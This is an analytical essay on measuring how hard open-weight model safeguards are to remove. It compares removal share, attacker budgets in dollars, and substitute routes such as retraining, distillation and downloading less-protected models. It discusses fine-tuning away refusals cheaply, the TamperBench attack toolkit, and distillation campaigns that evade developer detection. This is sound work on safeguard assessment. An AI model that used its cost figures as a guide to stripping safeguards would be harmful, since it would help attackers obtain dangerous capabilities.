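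Models can also supply specialised data. To make gpt-oss better at troubleshooting laboratory work, Wallace and colleagues had o3 insert errors into biological protocols from the internet, then trained gpt-oss to find them. They caution that assembling some of their datasets took more expertise than a novice would have.

Skill is harder to price. Tse and colleagues expect most misuse of the largest open-weight models to come from well-resourced actors, because running and fine-tuning them takes substantial compute and technical expertise. For smaller models, software already provides much of the expertise. A user of the *TamperBench* toolkit can start a 50-trial search for the best attack with one command that names the model, the attack and the number of trials.

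AI agents could erode the skill barrier further. AI companies are trying to build systems that can do machine-learning research, and adjusting a fine-tuning run until it works is a routine part of that work. An attacker with a capable agent would not need to understand learning rates but would need money for the agent's time and the failed runs, so cost would replace this expertise as the barrier. The need for expertise in biology may fall more slowly, since someone still has to recognise which data is worth training on and whether the model's answers are correct.

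A budget in money can include data and labor as well as computing. Suppose an attacker spends $200 on chips, $30,000 on data and $15,000 on an engineer. Computing is less than 0.5% of the $45,200 total, but a removal share would count only that $200. This is a strong reason to prefer money for safeguards that withhold knowledge, where data may be most of the expense. The attacker's other costs also help to set the budget, since a group that can pay for a laboratory and staff to produce a biological weapon is unlikely to give up over a $10,000 computing bill.

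### The reply from defenders of shares

Defenders of shares object that dollar figures age quickly. As prices fall, a budget of $10,000 buys more computing each year, so an attacker who couldn't afford to remove a safeguard at release may be able to a few years later. The price of a chip-hour doesn't affect a removal share, which compares operations with operations. Revising the budget every year would solve the problem for a closed model, which its developer can still change, but nobody can recall public weights. The assessor of an open-weight model therefore has to estimate how much computing an attacker will be able to buy throughout the period the safeguard is supposed to last.

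A fixed budget does become outdated as computing gets cheaper, but a share avoids this problem only by ignoring what an attacker can afford. If computing becomes ten times cheaper, a safeguard with a removal share of 1% still scores 1%, even though it now protects less because an attacker can remove it for a tenth of the old price.

Dollar figures also make it hard to compare defences across models. If two defences withstand the same number of tokens, one on a model with 0.6 billion parameters and the other on a model with 8 billion, the second appears about 13 times as expensive to remove only because its model is larger. The removal share leaves out model size, so researchers who want to know whether defences are improving have good reason to report that share.

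A less obvious weakness of fixed budgets is that the developer who wants to release the model often chooses the attacker. The budgets above range from less than a dollar to several million, and a developer could make almost any safeguard pass by choosing an attacker with a small enough budget. O'Brien and colleagues note that the risk from an open-weight model depends partly on the resources and goals of outsiders whom the developer doesn't control. Estimates of those resources are guesses, but choosing 1% of pretraining compute over 10% also involves a guess about attackers, and a percentage makes that guess harder to see. If a developer writes that a safeguard should stop a professional team with $100,000 for three years, critics can argue that such teams have more money or that three years is too short.

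## The case for comparing with the cheapest substitute model

An attacker who wants a dangerous capability has no special reason to get it from the model an evaluator is testing, and will use another model if it offers the same help for less effort. On this third view, the effort needed to remove a safeguard means little until the evaluator compares it with the effort the attacker's other options require.

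### The cheapest of four routes

The attacker can remove the safeguard, train a comparable model from scratch, distil one by training a student model on a stronger model's outputs, or take another finished model with weaker safeguards. The safeguard protects only up to the cost of the cheapest route:

protection = min(removal, retraining, distillation, another model)

The price of using another model includes the cost of stripping whatever safeguards that model has.

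The larger of the two invented models has 70 billion parameters and was pretrained on 15 trillion tokens. At the chip speed and rental price used earlier, its pretraining cost about $7.8 million, so a safeguard with a removal share of 10% costs about $780,000 to remove. If another developer has published an equally capable model with no safeguard, the attacker can download that model for free instead, and the 10% safeguard adds no protection.

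Less extreme cases also bring the figure down a long way:

| What else the attacker can use | Cheapest route | Cost | As a share of pretraining cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing comparable | Remove the safeguard | $780,000 | 10% |
| A stronger model to copy from, and an open model to train | Distil | $42,000 | 0.5% |
| An equally capable open model with ordinary refusal training | Fine-tune away the refusals | $20 | 0.0003% |
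| An equally capable open model with no safeguard | Download it | $0 | 0% |

The distillation figure assumes 4 billion tokens of the stronger model's answers, which is roughly enough to distil the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). At an assumed $10 per million tokens, the answers cost $40,000, and training a 70-billion-parameter model on them adds about $2,000. The $20 pays for one fine-tuning run of the maximum length in *TamperBench*.

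The same comparison shows how much compute a release saves an attacker. Before the release, the attacker has to retrain a model, distill one or use another model, whichever takes the least compute. After the release, the attacker can remove the safeguard instead if that takes less. The release therefore saves the compute needed for replacement minus the compute needed for removal, or nothing if removal needs more. When a free, unprotected equivalent already exists, the safeguard is useless, but the release is also harmless for that capability.

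Henderson and colleagues raised this problem in the 2023 published version of their 2022 paper. They wrote that keeping a model's weights private and offering it only through a controlled service works only if every developer able to train a similar model agrees to do the same, because attackers "can simply turn to this alternative" once one equally capable model is open. The argument applies equally to safeguards in the weights, including the self-destructing models they went on to propose.

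### Marginal risk in release decisions

Marginal risk is the danger a release adds beyond what people can do without it. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers estimate it before publishing weights by comparing the new model with existing tools and proprietary models. They regard the added risk as minimal if the new model only offers capabilities that are already cheap and easy to get. They observe that most evaluations still don't make this comparison systematically.

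In their framework, the result determines how much scrutiny a release gets. A model more capable than the best closed models gets the most intensive testing, an outside audit and continuous monitoring. A model about as capable as them gets a standard set of evaluations, and one well below them gets a simplified evaluation.

The closed frontier is an odd baseline. A closed model is a poor substitute for an open one, even if it is much more capable, when it refuses dangerous requests, its answers are screened and its operator cuts off suspicious accounts. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, judged that Z.AI's GLM-5.2 probably had the highest cyber capabilities of any open-weight model at its release but was still "significantly less capable" than the strongest closed American models. GLM-5.2 was probably the best hacking assistant available to a criminal whom the closed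 services turn away, even though it looks like a modest addition when compared with the closed frontier. Tse and colleagues partly correct for this by counting an open-weight model as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a closed one.

Marginal comparisons can also let small increases in risk accumulate. Suppose assessors approve any release that raises the best score among open models on some test of dangerous skill by no more than 3 points. After ten such releases the score could be 30 points higher, although every developer could show that its own model added very little. Tse and colleagues warn that small increases can compound, and advise developers to review the cumulative trend periodically. Comparing each release with a fixed baseline, such as the models available in a given year, would reveal the cumulative increase.

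### How good the substitutes are

Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into a single capability score. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, its researchers took the best open-weight model and found the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better than it. On average, that date was four months earlier. The average gap in score was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. When they required the open model to score higher than the closed model it was catching up with, the lag grew to six months.

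Both figures may be too low. Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, possibly because their developers tune them more for the public ones, and that companies with closed models don't always release their best ones. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis posted on the forum LessWrong, compares public with private benchmarks and estimates that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two.

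Two groups have separately measured the lag for hacking. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed like a closed model from February on narrow tasks and like one from the previous November on longer exercises. That is a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten in AISI's earlier tests. An October entry in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive put China six to twelve months behind, and that ten weeks later the Chinese company Moonshot released a model that rivalled leading American ones on key benchmarks. Both can be true, because he was talking about the most dangerous cyber capabilities.

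A company worried about the theft of a closed model can read the lag as how long a thief would have a model that no free model matches. A developer about to publish weights needs to compare its model with other open models, which can be very close in capability. In Epoch AI's data, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 and Z.AI's GLM-5.1 scored 149.9. They came out 13 days apart in April 2026, and the gap between their scores is well within the uncertainty of either one. A strong safeguard on one model would have achieved little without a comparable safeguard on the other.

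General scores don't measure how well protected a substitute is, and the kind of protection matters a lot. An open model with ordinary refusal training is nearly as useful to an attacker as one with none, because removing refusals takes so little compute. A model whose developer kept dangerous biology out of its pretraining data is a much worse substitute for someone who wants that biology. Tse and colleagues describe such filtering as one of the most durable defences available. The staged release of GLM-5.3, by contrast, doesn't restrain anyone who now has the weights, and the filtered models that O'Brien and colleagues trained are far too small to compete with it. To estimate how much compute an attacker would need with each substitute, an assessor would have to know what each leading open developer had filtered. A single capable model trained on unfiltered data would be enough to set the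 minimum for everyone.

### What a student model learns, and what it costs

Distillation means fine-tuning a model (the student) on a stronger model's (the teacher's) responses to many prompts. According to OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, a student can learn from a teacher's answers, its reasoning, or its judgments about which answers are better. Reasoning is especially valuable because it contains intermediate steps that the final answer leaves out. Many companies train their own smaller models this way, which is legitimate when they own the teacher or have permission to copy it.

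The process seems to take very little compute compared with pretraining. One published student of DeepSeek-R1 was built from Qwen2.5-14B, an open Alibaba model with 14 billion parameters. By the usual formula, training it on 4 billion tokens takes about 3.4 × 10²⁰ operations. Generating those tokens with R1, which uses 37 billion parameters per token, takes roughly 3 × 10²⁰ more. The total is less than 0.02% of the 4 × 10²⁴ operations that Epoch AI estimates for R1's training.

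But the student, Qwen2.5-14B, was already a capable model, and Alibaba had used about 1.6 × 10²⁴ operations to train it, 40% of R1's total. An attacker who also had to do that training would save little more than half the compute and get a weaker model. Distillation takes little compute mainly because other developers give away good student models, so the compute an attacker needs depends on which open models are already available.

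Students also fall short of their teachers, and smaller ones fall further short. The scores that Epoch AI collected are for two sets of mathematics problems, AIME (hard competition questions) and MATH, and for GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions:

| Model | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Student, 32 billion parameters | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
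| Student, 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Student, 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student, 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The 7-billion-parameter student lost less than 5 points on MATH but more than 22 on the science questions. This may be partly because small models have less room for facts, since Epoch AI also reports that OpenAI's "mini" models often do worse at recalling knowledge. Difficulty matters too, since the same student lost 24 points on AIME, a harder mathematics test.

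Epoch AI also estimated how much extra pretraining the students would have needed to reach the same scores without distillation. Distillation reduced the pretraining compute needed several-fold on GPQA and by multiple orders of magnitude on MATH. Across a broad range of abilities, Epoch AI tentatively estimates a several-fold saving. One piece of evidence is that Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the tokens, although distillation was only part of its training. The savings are much larger for someone who wants only a narrow skill, as many attackers presumably do.

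### What companies disclosed in 2026

Developers now accuse rivals of distilling their models on a large scale. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes more than 16 million exchanges with Claude models, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to three Chinese laboratories: MiniMax (over 13 million), Moonshot (3.4 million) and DeepSeek (150,000). In June, Anthropic told US senators that Alibaba was responsible for another 28.8 million exchanges between April and June, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims that China's Alibaba used 25,000 fake accounts*.

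OpenAI had made similar accusations against DeepSeek in a February letter to a US House committee. In September, OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* reported that the company had stopped a campaign aimed at its models' hidden reasoning, which had begun by early July. The same month, the NSA, CISA and FBI named six companies, including Z.AI, in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The agencies put the total at billions of tokens since late 2024 and described distillation as the core of the companies' development strategy.

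This evidence comes from the accused companies' competitors and from a government that wants to keep its lead over China. China has rejected the claims, and the American companies face accusations over their own training data, according to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*. The scale seems credible, since Anthropic says it traced some of the traffic to particular researchers. It is harder to know how much the copying helped. Epoch AI guesses that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens, or nearly 8,000 per exchange. That length is plausible for long coding tasks, and the total would be 25 times what the models distilled from R1 apparently needed. Even so, Epoch AI doubts that distillation can make up for having a tenth of a rival's compute, partly because strong reasoning usually also requires large-scale reinforcement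 learning.

The accused matter here because several of them publish their weights, though none is the kind of attacker that a safeguard against bioterrorism is meant to stop. If a company with thousands of chips has already paid to distil a leading model and released the result, a criminal group doesn't need to distil one itself, and the replacement cost falls for everybody.

### General ability and dangerous knowledge

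According to Anthropic's February account, the three laboratories were mostly after reasoning, coding and tool use, and weapons knowledge is not on the list. This matters because a student model can gain general ability from a teacher model's harmless answers, but it can get dangerous knowledge from the teacher only if the teacher has it and will supply it.

Hacking is the clearest case where general ability is enough. OpenAI's models help people write programs and find flaws in their own software, and a student model trained on many such answers may learn skills that also work for attacks. To study this, OpenAI's researchers trained some copies of a pretrained student on what an ordinary user sees, including final answers and summaries of the reasoning, and other copies on the teacher model's exact reasoning. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised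 Attacks* reports that the students trained on the exact reasoning generally did better on cybersecurity tests and kept an advantage after further reinforcement learning. A teacher that refuses to write malicious code can therefore still pass on much of the underlying skill.

Knowledge of how to make a pathogen more dangerous is different, because coding answers don't contain it. A teacher model trained on filtered data may lack it. A teacher that has it may refuse to provide it, and the company running the model can block the answer and close the account. Distillation requires many answers, so the attacker would have to defeat those protections repeatedly and undetected. An attacker who could do that would already be getting the forbidden help, and would have little need for a student model except to keep using it after losing access or to pass it on. Similarly, anyone with an open model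 that will supply dangerous biology on request already has the substitute.

Distillation may well be the cheapest way around a safeguard against hacking, then. The main threat to a safeguard that withholds biological knowledge is more likely to be another open model trained on unfiltered data. General ability still helps an attacker in biology to some extent. Tse and colleagues point out that filtering doesn't stop a model from using dangerous information supplied with a request. A distilled model that reasons well will make better use of that information.

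### When there is no substitute

A model ahead of all others has no free equivalent, so its developer can't use the substitute argument to excuse a weak safeguard. If someone stole the weights of the best closed model today, comparable open models would probably be months away. The thief's alternatives to removing the safeguard would be retraining and distillation, which would be slow and probably give a worse result. The full amount of compute needed to remove the safeguard would therefore matter. The same holds for an open model that leads other open models in one dangerous skill, as GLM-5.2 apparently did.

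That protection lasts only until a rival catches up or retraining becomes cheap enough. A few months can still help, especially in cybersecurity, where defenders can use the time to repair their software. The protection also matters only if the harm requires capabilities that rival models lack. Epoch AI's researchers found that GLM-5.3 could turn published Firefox security fixes that had not yet reached users into working attacks, for about $1,000 each. An attacker who wants only to do this doesn't need a stronger model, so a stronger model's safeguards would not prevent the attack.

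Developers can also reply that large-scale distillation is detectable. Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) estimates from early evidence that new defences have cut the data distillers collect by around 90% to 99%. OpenAI says that in its internal tests, attempts to recover the reasoning behind an earlier answer now succeed 0.2% of the time, down from 54%. If these numbers hold up, distillation will become a more expensive substitute, and the cost of removing safeguards will matter more.

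These figures don't prove that the route is closing. They come from the companies themselves, and they measure data collected or attempts that succeed, not how capable the resulting students are. MiniMax had also made millions of exchanges by the time it was detected, and when Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within a day. A 90% cut to the 100 billion tokens that MiniMax may have collected would leave 10 billion, still more than twice the amount that was enough for R1. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* says detection is unlikely to stop the practice entirely, and cites a report that the American company Thinking Machines used Moonshot's open Kimi K2.5, among other models, to generate early training data. The developer of an open model has no traffic to monitor when the student runs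 that model on its own machines.

### If every developer waits for the others

The most serious objection concerns what happens when everyone reasons this way. Suppose companies A and B publish equally capable models and nobody else has anything as good. Each can add a safeguard that costs $780,000 to remove. The table shows what an attacker then has to pay:

| | B has no safeguard | B has a safeguard |
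|---|---|---|
| A has no safeguard | $0 | $0 |
| A has a safeguard | $0 | $780,000 |

While neither A nor B has a safeguard, each can truthfully report that adding one alone would achieve nothing. The attacker's cost stays at zero if both companies therefore do nothing, but would rise to $780,000 if both added safeguards. With ten companies the problem is worse, because nine can build safeguards and still get no benefit until the tenth does.

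A rule that judges each release only against existing substitutes would reward this waiting. One remedy is a common standard for all developers of sufficiently capable open models, so that no company has to go first. Such a standard is still far off. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the White House's voluntary framework for reviewing cyber risk reportedly didn't cover open models as of August 2026. A standard in one country would also leave developers elsewhere free to supply the substitute.

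A company still has a reason to act before the rest agree. Unprotected models that are already public don't improve much by themselves, and new models overtake them within months. An attacker limited to the old models stays near today's level of capability. Whether attackers get more than that depends on models that companies have yet to release and can still decide to safeguard. Going first may also have little downside, at least for filtering, since Tse and colleagues cite studies in which filtering did not harm performance on unrelated tasks.

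## How quickly falling training costs make a safeguard irrelevant

Training a model of a given ability costs less every year, so the cheapest way to get around a safeguard changes over time. A removal share doesn't reflect this because it is measured against the original training run, whose cost is fixed. If a model cost $10 million to train in 2025, someone else may be able to train an equally capable one for a small fraction of that by 2029. Once training a new model costs less than removing the safeguard, attackers can ignore the safeguard, however strong it is.

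### Cheaper chips and better methods

Training gets cheaper partly because chips do more arithmetic per dollar. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) puts this improvement at about 1.5× a year over six decades, while *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses 1.3×. Cheaper chips lower the costs of removing a safeguard and of retraining by the same factor.

The other cause is algorithmic progress, the improvement in methods that lowers the compute needed for a given capability. At a rate of 3× a year, the compute needed falls to a third each year. By definition, this reduces the compute needed for retraining, but it may help less with removing a safeguard, because that has to start from the released model's design and whatever the original training left in the weights. If so, the compute needed for retraining falls towards the compute needed for removal and eventually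 drops below it.

Improvements in algorithms and hardware multiply, as *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) points out. The paper found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a landmark image classifier from 2012, fell 44-fold by 2019. Moore's law would have made chips 11 times more efficient over the same period, so together the two would have cut the cost of matching AlexNet by a factor of about 480.

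### The Evo2 calculation

A back-of-envelope calculation from 2026 applies these trends to Evo2, a 40-billion-parameter model trained to predict DNA sequences from the genomes of more than 128,000 species. Training it cost an estimated $10 million. If better hardware cuts training costs by 1.4× a year and better algorithms cut them by 3×, the combined reduction is 4.2× a year. At that rate, the cost of training an equivalent model falls below $100,000 after about 3.2 years and below $10,000 after about 4.8. The original calculation gives about four and six years, which overstates how much time defenders have. With hardware improvements alone, the cost would take nearly 14 years to fall below $100,000.

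Even a perfect safeguard, with a removal share of 100%, would therefore keep out an attacker with $10,000 for less than five years. For weaker safeguards, the calculation uses this rule:

removal cost today > attacker's budget × total fall in costs over the period

Over three years, costs fall by a factor of about 2.7 under the hardware trend alone and about 74 under both trends. To still keep out an attacker with a $10,000 budget in three years, a safeguard must cost about $27,000 to remove today under the hardware trend alone, or $740,000 under both. The larger sum is 7.4% of Evo2's training cost and thousands of times the estimated cost of the attack in *Deep Ignorance*, which is about $200.

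The $740,000 requirement depends on the assumption that better algorithms reduce an attacker's cost of removing a safeguard as much as the cost of retraining a model. If they reduce only the cost of retraining, the defender has to meet two separate conditions: removal must cost more than $27,000 today, and retraining must cost more than $740,000. Evo2 easily meets the second, so its safeguard would need a removal share of only about 0.27% to meet the first.

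The 3× rate is also uncertain for Evo2, because the rate comes from research on language models and Evo2 works with DNA. Hernandez and Brown's result for image classifiers comes to about 1.7× a year. At that pace, the cost of retraining Evo2 would take 5.3 years to fall below $100,000.

### When retraining becomes the cheaper route

The same reasoning gives a date for any removal share. Suppose pretraining cost P at release and the removal share is s. Hardware improves by a factor h each year and algorithms by a factor a, and for now algorithms do nothing for removal. After t years:

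retraining cost = P ÷ (h × a)^t

removal cost = s × P ÷ h^t

Setting these equal cancels both P and h, which leaves s = 1 ÷ a^t, or:

t = ln(1/s) ÷ ln(a)

This is the time until retraining costs no more than removal:

| Removal share at release | Algorithms improve 3× a year | 6× | 16× | 60× |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.1 years | 1.3 years | 0.8 years | 0.6 years |
| 1% | 4.2 years | 2.6 years | 1.7 years | 1.1 years |
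| 0.01% | 8.4 years | 5.1 years | 3.3 years | 2.2 years |

The table gives the time after which a stronger safeguard would make no difference, not how long a safeguard protects a model. The weakest safeguard has the longest time because it takes so little compute to remove. With a share of 0.01%, removing the safeguard remains for years cheaper than training a new model.

The next table shows how an attacker's cost in dollars changes over time for a model that cost $10 million to train, assuming hardware improves 1.4× a year and algorithms improve 3×. The attacker pays to either retrain the model or remove the safeguard, whichever is cheaper.

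| Years after release | Retraining | Removal, 10% share | Removal, 1% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $10 million | $1 million | $100,000 |
| 1 | $2.4 million | $714,000 | $71,000 |
| 2 | $567,000 | $510,000 | $51,000 |
| 3 | $135,000 | $364,000 | $36,000 |
| 4 | $32,000 | $260,000 | $26,000 |
| 5 | $7,700 | $186,000 | $19,000 |

At release, removing the 10% safeguard costs an attacker ten times as much as removing the 1% safeguard. By the fourth year, an attacker facing the 10% safeguard would retrain instead for $32,000, only $6,000 more than it costs to remove the 1% safeguard. A year later, attackers facing either safeguard would retrain and pay the same.

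Better methods may also make removal cheaper. If those methods improve by a factor r each year, the formula becomes t = ln(1/s) ÷ ln(a/r), as long as r is smaller than a. If algorithms improve 3× a year and removal methods 1.5×, retraining becomes as cheap as removing a 10% safeguard after 3.3 years instead of 2.1. The defender is worse off despite the longer time, because the attacker never pays more than before and at some dates pays less. After three years, removal would cost about $108,000, compared with $135,000 for retraining. If both improve 3× a year, retraining never becomes as cheap as removal and the share stays at 10%, but the price of removal drops from $1 million to about $13,500 in three years.

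How much algorithmic progress helps someone remove a safeguard depends on where that progress comes from. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small models with older and newer methods, then extrapolated the differences to larger runs. They estimate that two changes account for 88% of the gains they could reconstruct (on a logarithmic scale). One was the switch from the LSTM, an older kind of network, to the transformer that language models use today. The other was a better balance between model size and amount of training text. Neither change helps someone fine-tuning a finished transformer.

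Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a 2026 newsletter essay, attributes much more of the progress to better data, including text that stronger models generate. An attacker could use some of that progress, since a smaller, better-chosen set of training texts should restore missing knowledge with less compute. However, most of the industry's work on data has gone into general ability, not the subjects that safeguards withhold. Overall, removal probably benefits from algorithmic progress, but less than retraining does.

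### How fast methods improve

Estimates of the annual rate differ by more than a factor of 20, partly because researchers measure different things. The familiar 3× comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which covers pretraining between 2012 and 2023. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combined 38 benchmarks into one capability score and estimated how quickly the compute needed to reach a given score fell. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from MIRI, an institute concerned with catastrophic risks from AI, measured how quickly later models matched earlier ones with less compute. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) pooled four estimates, giving most weight to the compute needed to run models.

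| Source | What the rate covers | Central rate per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Pretraining | 3× | 1.5× to 64× |
| Ho and colleagues | Mostly pretraining, without distilled models | 6× | 1× to 50× |
| MIRI | Catching up with earlier models | 16× or 60×, depending on the average | 2× to 200×, around an overall guess of 20× |
| Epoch AI | All training compute, as the author's best guess | 10× | 2× to 50× |
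| Tadepalli | Four estimates pooled, mainly for running models | 2.5× | 1.5× to 7.5× |

The ranges are wide because there is little data. Ho and colleagues had to separate the effects of better methods and more compute, which is hard because methods improved while compute grew. They looked at families of models that a developer had trained with one recipe at several sizes, which shows how much extra compute improves ability, and credited the remaining improvement to better methods. Only three families had enough data, all from Meta's Llama series and with four models each. The first family implies about 5× a year, the second 4× and the third 20×, and Ho and colleagues couldn't explain why the third was so different.

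The 3× figure is also questionable because its method treats every developer as equally skilled at any given date. The Epoch AI essay, whose author also worked on that earlier paper, reports a critic's argument that the true rate could therefore be as much as nine times slower than estimated. The essay's author calls the evidence "pretty shoddy" but still thinks a rate of several times a year is likely, because different approaches keep giving that result.

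The catch-up estimate uses a simpler method. For each of a series of scores on an index of ten benchmarks, the author measured how fast the least training compute any model had used to reach that score fell over time. The median rate was 16× a year and a weighted average was about 60×, but rates for individual scores ranged from 2× to 30,000×. As a check, the author compared two of Alibaba's open models released seven and a half months apart. The later one did better with about a tenth of the compute, which would be 40× over a year.

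A commenter on the full version of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* objected that developers increasingly tune their models to benchmarks, and that newer reasoning models save on training partly by using more compute when they answer. Both would exaggerate the fall in the cost of real ability. The commenter and the author still agreed that 3× per year is too low for catch-up progress. The author forecast that the compute needed to match a leading DeepSeek model would fall 20-fold between September 2025 and September 2026, and the commenter forecast a fall of about 13-fold.

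Other evidence suggests slower progress. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell 5× to 10× a year. They attributed about 3× a year to algorithms, after using open models to remove the effect of competition and adjusting for cheaper hardware. That rate is for running models, not training them. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, estimated the best scores that models reach at each level of pretraining compute. On four of six benchmarks, limits fitted to earlier models still described later ones well, which leaves little room for rapid progress at a fixed amount of compute. They single out mathematical reasoning as the exception, where the limit kept rising.

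Algorithmic progress may also be slower for small training runs. By an earlier estimate, algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, or about 2.5× a year. At small scales, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues could account for less than a 100-fold gain over that period, or at most about 1.5× a year. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats this bias towards large runs as settled, but Epoch AI is more cautious because the experiments used very small models, so conclusions about large ones require extrapolating across five orders of magnitude. If the bias is real, the cost of retraining will fall more slowly as the run gets smaller and comes within reach of poorer attackers.

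The appropriate rate depends on who does the retraining. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, analysed 809 models and separated progress shared across the field from the advantages of particular companies. Shared progress cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 7.5 between early 2023 and late 2024, or a little over 3× a year. Among major developers, the least compute used to reach one fairly low score fell 50-fold in about two years, which is 6× a year or more. An attacker who trains alone gets the shared methods but not the companies' secrets, so a rate near 3× seems reasonable for that attacker. The faster catch-up rates are better for estimating when another developer will publish an efficient substitute. They also include the benefits of distillation, so an assessor who has already estimated distillation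 as a separate route would count it twice by using them.

Mertens and colleagues also found that efficiency varies widely between models from the same company. After they allowed for release date, a model near the top of the range got 41 times as much out of its compute as one near the bottom. This is a problem for any measure that divides by the original training compute. If a developer used ten times as much compute as an efficient competitor would have needed, removing a safeguard with a 10% removal share already takes as much compute as training a replacement model. The formula above would give that safeguard another 2.1 years if efficiency improves 3× a year, but it is already irrelevant.

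### GPT-2, seven years later

GPT-2 is a well-documented example of an old model becoming cheap to retrain. OpenAI trained it in 2019 on 32 of Google's chips for a week, which cost about $43,000. In January 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a former director of AI at Tesla, reported that his open-source software nanochat could train a model that scores slightly higher than GPT-2 across 22 tests in about three hours for $73. In his announcement, which Willison (2026) reproduces, he put the cost reduction at 600-fold over seven years, or about 2.5× a year.

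Earlier reproductions of GPT-2 help separate the effects of hardware and software. Tom's Hardware's *Former Tesla AI Director reproduces GPT-2 in 24 hours for only $672* describes a 2024 run on one machine with eight H100 chips, and attributes the saving mainly to the hardware. By October 2025 the same kind of machine could slightly beat GPT-2 in 12 hours, according to Willison in *nanochat*, and by January it took 3.04 hours. nanochat's *Time-to-GPT-2 Leaderboard* shows that contributors had cut this to 2.76 hours a week later. Much of the 64-fold fall in cost up to 2024 therefore came from better chips, while the roughly ninefold fall from $672 to $73 came almost entirely from software.

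In 2019, avoiding a perfect safeguard on GPT-2 by training a comparable model would have cost $43,000, and it would now cost $73. That fall is much slower than the Evo2 calculation would predict, since a rate of 4.2× a year would have brought the cost to about $2 after seven years. One possible reason is that GPT-2 is a small model, where Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues would expect slower progress. But people have also been competing to train GPT-2 faster, which few other models attract, so its cost may have fallen faster than it otherwise would have. Matching GPT-2 on 22 tests also doesn't show that the new model equals it at everything.

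### What a delay is worth

Someone who accepts all of this can still think safeguards are worth building, because a delay gives other people time to prepare. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) explains why a new capability usually takes time to spread. Greater efficiency lets more people afford a given level of performance (the access effect) and gives everyone more performance for the same money (the performance effect). In the paper's illustration, a large investor reaches a new capability first, and by the time an actor with a moderate budget reaches it, the large investor has something considerably better.

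During that interval, governments and companies can study what the capability makes possible and prepare for its spread, possibly using the better models that only large investors have. For dangerous biology, they might improve the screening of DNA orders or stockpile treatments. Releasing the weights without a safeguard ends the interval at once, because everybody gets the capability. A good safeguard can restore some or all of the interval.

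The time it restores depends on the attacker's budget. For the same $10 million model and rates, a safeguard with a 1% share holds for about two years against an attacker with $50,000, until the cost of removal falls to that amount. Safeguards with 10% and 100% shares both hold for 3.7 years, until the cost of retraining falls to $50,000. Against this attacker, raising the share above about 1.7% adds no time, because retraining becomes affordable before removal does. An attacker with $500,000 could afford to retrain after 2.1 years, and a safeguard needs a share of about 10% to hold that long. Strong safeguards therefore matter most against well-funded attackers, although they hold for less time against them.

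Faster progress shortens all of these periods. If algorithms improve 20× a year, the $50,000 attacker can afford to retrain after 1.6 years, which is very little time to develop and distribute a vaccine. The delay is also much less useful if nobody has planned how to use it. A developer who cites the delay to justify a release should be able to say which defences will be ready by when.

The cost of training a model to a fixed level of ability falls over time, but more capable models could start with higher retraining costs. A protection method that comes too late to help with Evo2 could therefore still be useful for its more capable successors.

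### Restating the share each year

One way to keep the measure up to date is to recalculate it every year against the compute that retraining would need at that point. *The Closing Window* (2026) similarly argues that governments that monitor training runs above a compute threshold have to lower it as efficiency improves, or they will miss dangerous models. Lowering the threshold eventually stops working, for example if a single consumer graphics chip is enough to train a dangerous model.

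However, restating the share using current retraining compute gives a misleading measure of the safeguard's strength. If removal takes the same compute as before while retraining takes a third as much each year, a 1% share becomes 3% after a year, 9% after two, 27% after three and 81% after four. The safeguard seems to get stronger, even though removal has become almost four times cheaper in dollars and retraining is about to make the safeguard irrelevant. The restated share does show how close that point is.

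A better yearly figure, which would fall as protection weakens, would divide the least compute an attacker currently needs, by any route, by the compute of the original training run. If algorithmic efficiency improves 3× a year, a safeguard that takes 10% of the original compute to remove would score 10% for the first two years, 3.7% after three and 1.2% after four. The figure still leaves out falling hardware prices, so it would need to be reported with a dollar cost.

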